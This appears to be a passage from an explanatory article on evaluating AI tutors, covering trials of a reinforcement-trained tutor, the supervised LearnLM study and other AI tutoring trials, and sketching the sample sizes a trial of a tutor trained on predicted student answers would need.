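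For five weeks, 56 children used either this version or one in which experts had fixed the order of the owl's reactions. The average total reward was 42% higher than on the old records. Reading improved in both groups, from the 38th to the 53rd percentile with the trained owl and from the 34th to the 51st with the experts' version. The difference between the groups was not significant. Motivation fell in both groups, but the fall was significant only with the trained owl.

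The trained owl's policy hadn't stabilised by the end of the trial, which the researchers had planned to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could easily have missed a small one. The total reward also depends on how much each child played. Even so, the researchers couldn't tell from a rising reward whether their owl was better than the simpler one.

Riedmann and colleagues cite a more encouraging review by the group behind the matrix. In 21 of 36 trials with real learners, at least one trained policy significantly outperformed every alternative the researchers tried. But 71% of the favourable trials had compared the trained policy only with random choices or with other trained policies of no proven value. Trained policies did best at tasks such as spacing out vocabulary practice, where psychologists already had good models of forgetting. None clearly beat all the alternatives at ordering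 material in which one idea depends on another, as in most school mathematics.

Classroom trials of language-model tutors have begun to measure several outcomes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports fuller results from the LearnLM trial, which involved 165 students in five British secondary schools. Students who got a question wrong either received a written hint or chatted with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or the LearnLM model, with a person checking every message the model wrote.

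| Correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later question on the same mistake | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The three kinds of help ranked in the same order on all three outcomes, which is some evidence that the next answer can be a usable guide to their ranking, but it was a poor guide to the size of the differences. Human tutors beat written hints by 26 percentage points on the second attempt and by less than five on the next unit. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 1.8 points on the second attempt and 5.5 on the next unit, although the 95% interval for the 5.5-point lead runs from −1.4 to 12.4.

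The supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often because another probing question would have frustrated the student. The results therefore reflect both the model and its supervisors. If a tutor trained on predicted answers were used without supervision, nobody would be there to notice the student's frustration.

Eedi began a larger trial in 2026. According to Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial compares written material, human tutors and two versions of a supervised AI tutor, one of which also has access to the student's history. The main outcome is a standardised maths test from outside the platform. Eedi's *Launched* gives the final size as 1,525 students in ten schools over 12 weeks. Eedi has not yet reported the results.

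Other trials have been less favourable to AI. Oreopoulos and Low found that access to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier studies found for Khan Academy without AI. Students wrote to the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, so better messages would have reached few of them. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes a study in which AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a trial with 2,379 American undergraduates. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online learning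 system by 0.90.

These trials give a realistic idea of the effects to expect and how many students are needed to measure them, although none tested a tutor trained on predicted answers.

### A trial of the trained tutor

The most informative check would compare two tutors that differ only in whether predicted answers counted in training. Scarlatos and colleagues already know how to make both: the tutor with $\lambda = 0.5$, and one with $\lambda = 0$, for which only the rubric counts. Comparing the trained tutor with no tutor would be less useful, because a gain could come from the extra attention or from what the model had learned from GPT-4o.

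After several weeks of lessons with a randomly assigned tutor, students would solve new problems alone. Four weeks later, they would solve more, mixed in with problems on other topics. This second test would be the main outcome. Testing without the tutor matters because, as *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found, AI tools improve students' work while they have them, but the effects are mixed once they don't. The researchers would include every assigned student in the analysis, even those who hardly used the tutor, because those who keep using it may be the ones who find it easy.

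For two equal groups, the number of students needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1-R^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that a pre-trial test can explain. Eedi Labs assumed an $R^2$ of 0.5, which halves the number of students needed.

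A difference of 0.1 is about five percentage points on a problem that half the students can solve. To detect it, the researchers need $n$ = 15.7 × 0.5/0.01 = 785 students in each group, so they have to enrol 981 per group if a fifth of the students miss the later test.

| True difference on the later test | Students tested in each group | Students enrolled in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 196 | about 490 |
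| 0.1 | 785 | about 1,960 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | about 7,850 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many students. A year of Khan Academy with Khanmigo had an effect of less than 0.1. The difference between two versions of one tutor could well be even smaller, so 1,960 students may not be enough.

Assigning whole classes rather than individual students would also raise the number of students needed, because classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike. If 20 students in each class of 25 take the later test, and the correlation between classmates' scores is 0.1, the number tested must rise by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The trial would then need 228 classes and 5,700 students. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes an Eedi trial of similar size, with about 236 classes and 5,900 students, planned for the 2026–27 school year. Each student talks to the tutor alone,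 so the researchers could probably avoid this increase by assigning students individually.

Testing the tutor's effect on the next answer takes far fewer students than testing its effect on the target. If the trained tutor raised the chance of a correct reply by 0.18, about 120 students in each group, answering one question each, would usually be enough to detect the increase. The researchers would know early whether the prediction had been right, but would need the rest of the trial to find out whether the target had improved.

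| Correct replies during tutoring | Later test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | Better | Training on predicted answers helped these students learn |
| More | No better, or worse | The predictions were right and the target was wrong |
| No more | No better | LLMKT's predictions didn't carry over to real students |
| No more | Better | The tutor taught better in some way that next answers don't measure |

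A finding of "no better" is informative only if its confidence interval is narrow. With 785 students tested in each group, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.07, so a small benefit or a small loss would still be possible.

The trial would also produce the first records linking LLMKT's predictions to what students could do a month later. Developers could use these records to estimate the correlation on which Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee depends, and to train a model that predicts the later test result instead of the student's next reply.
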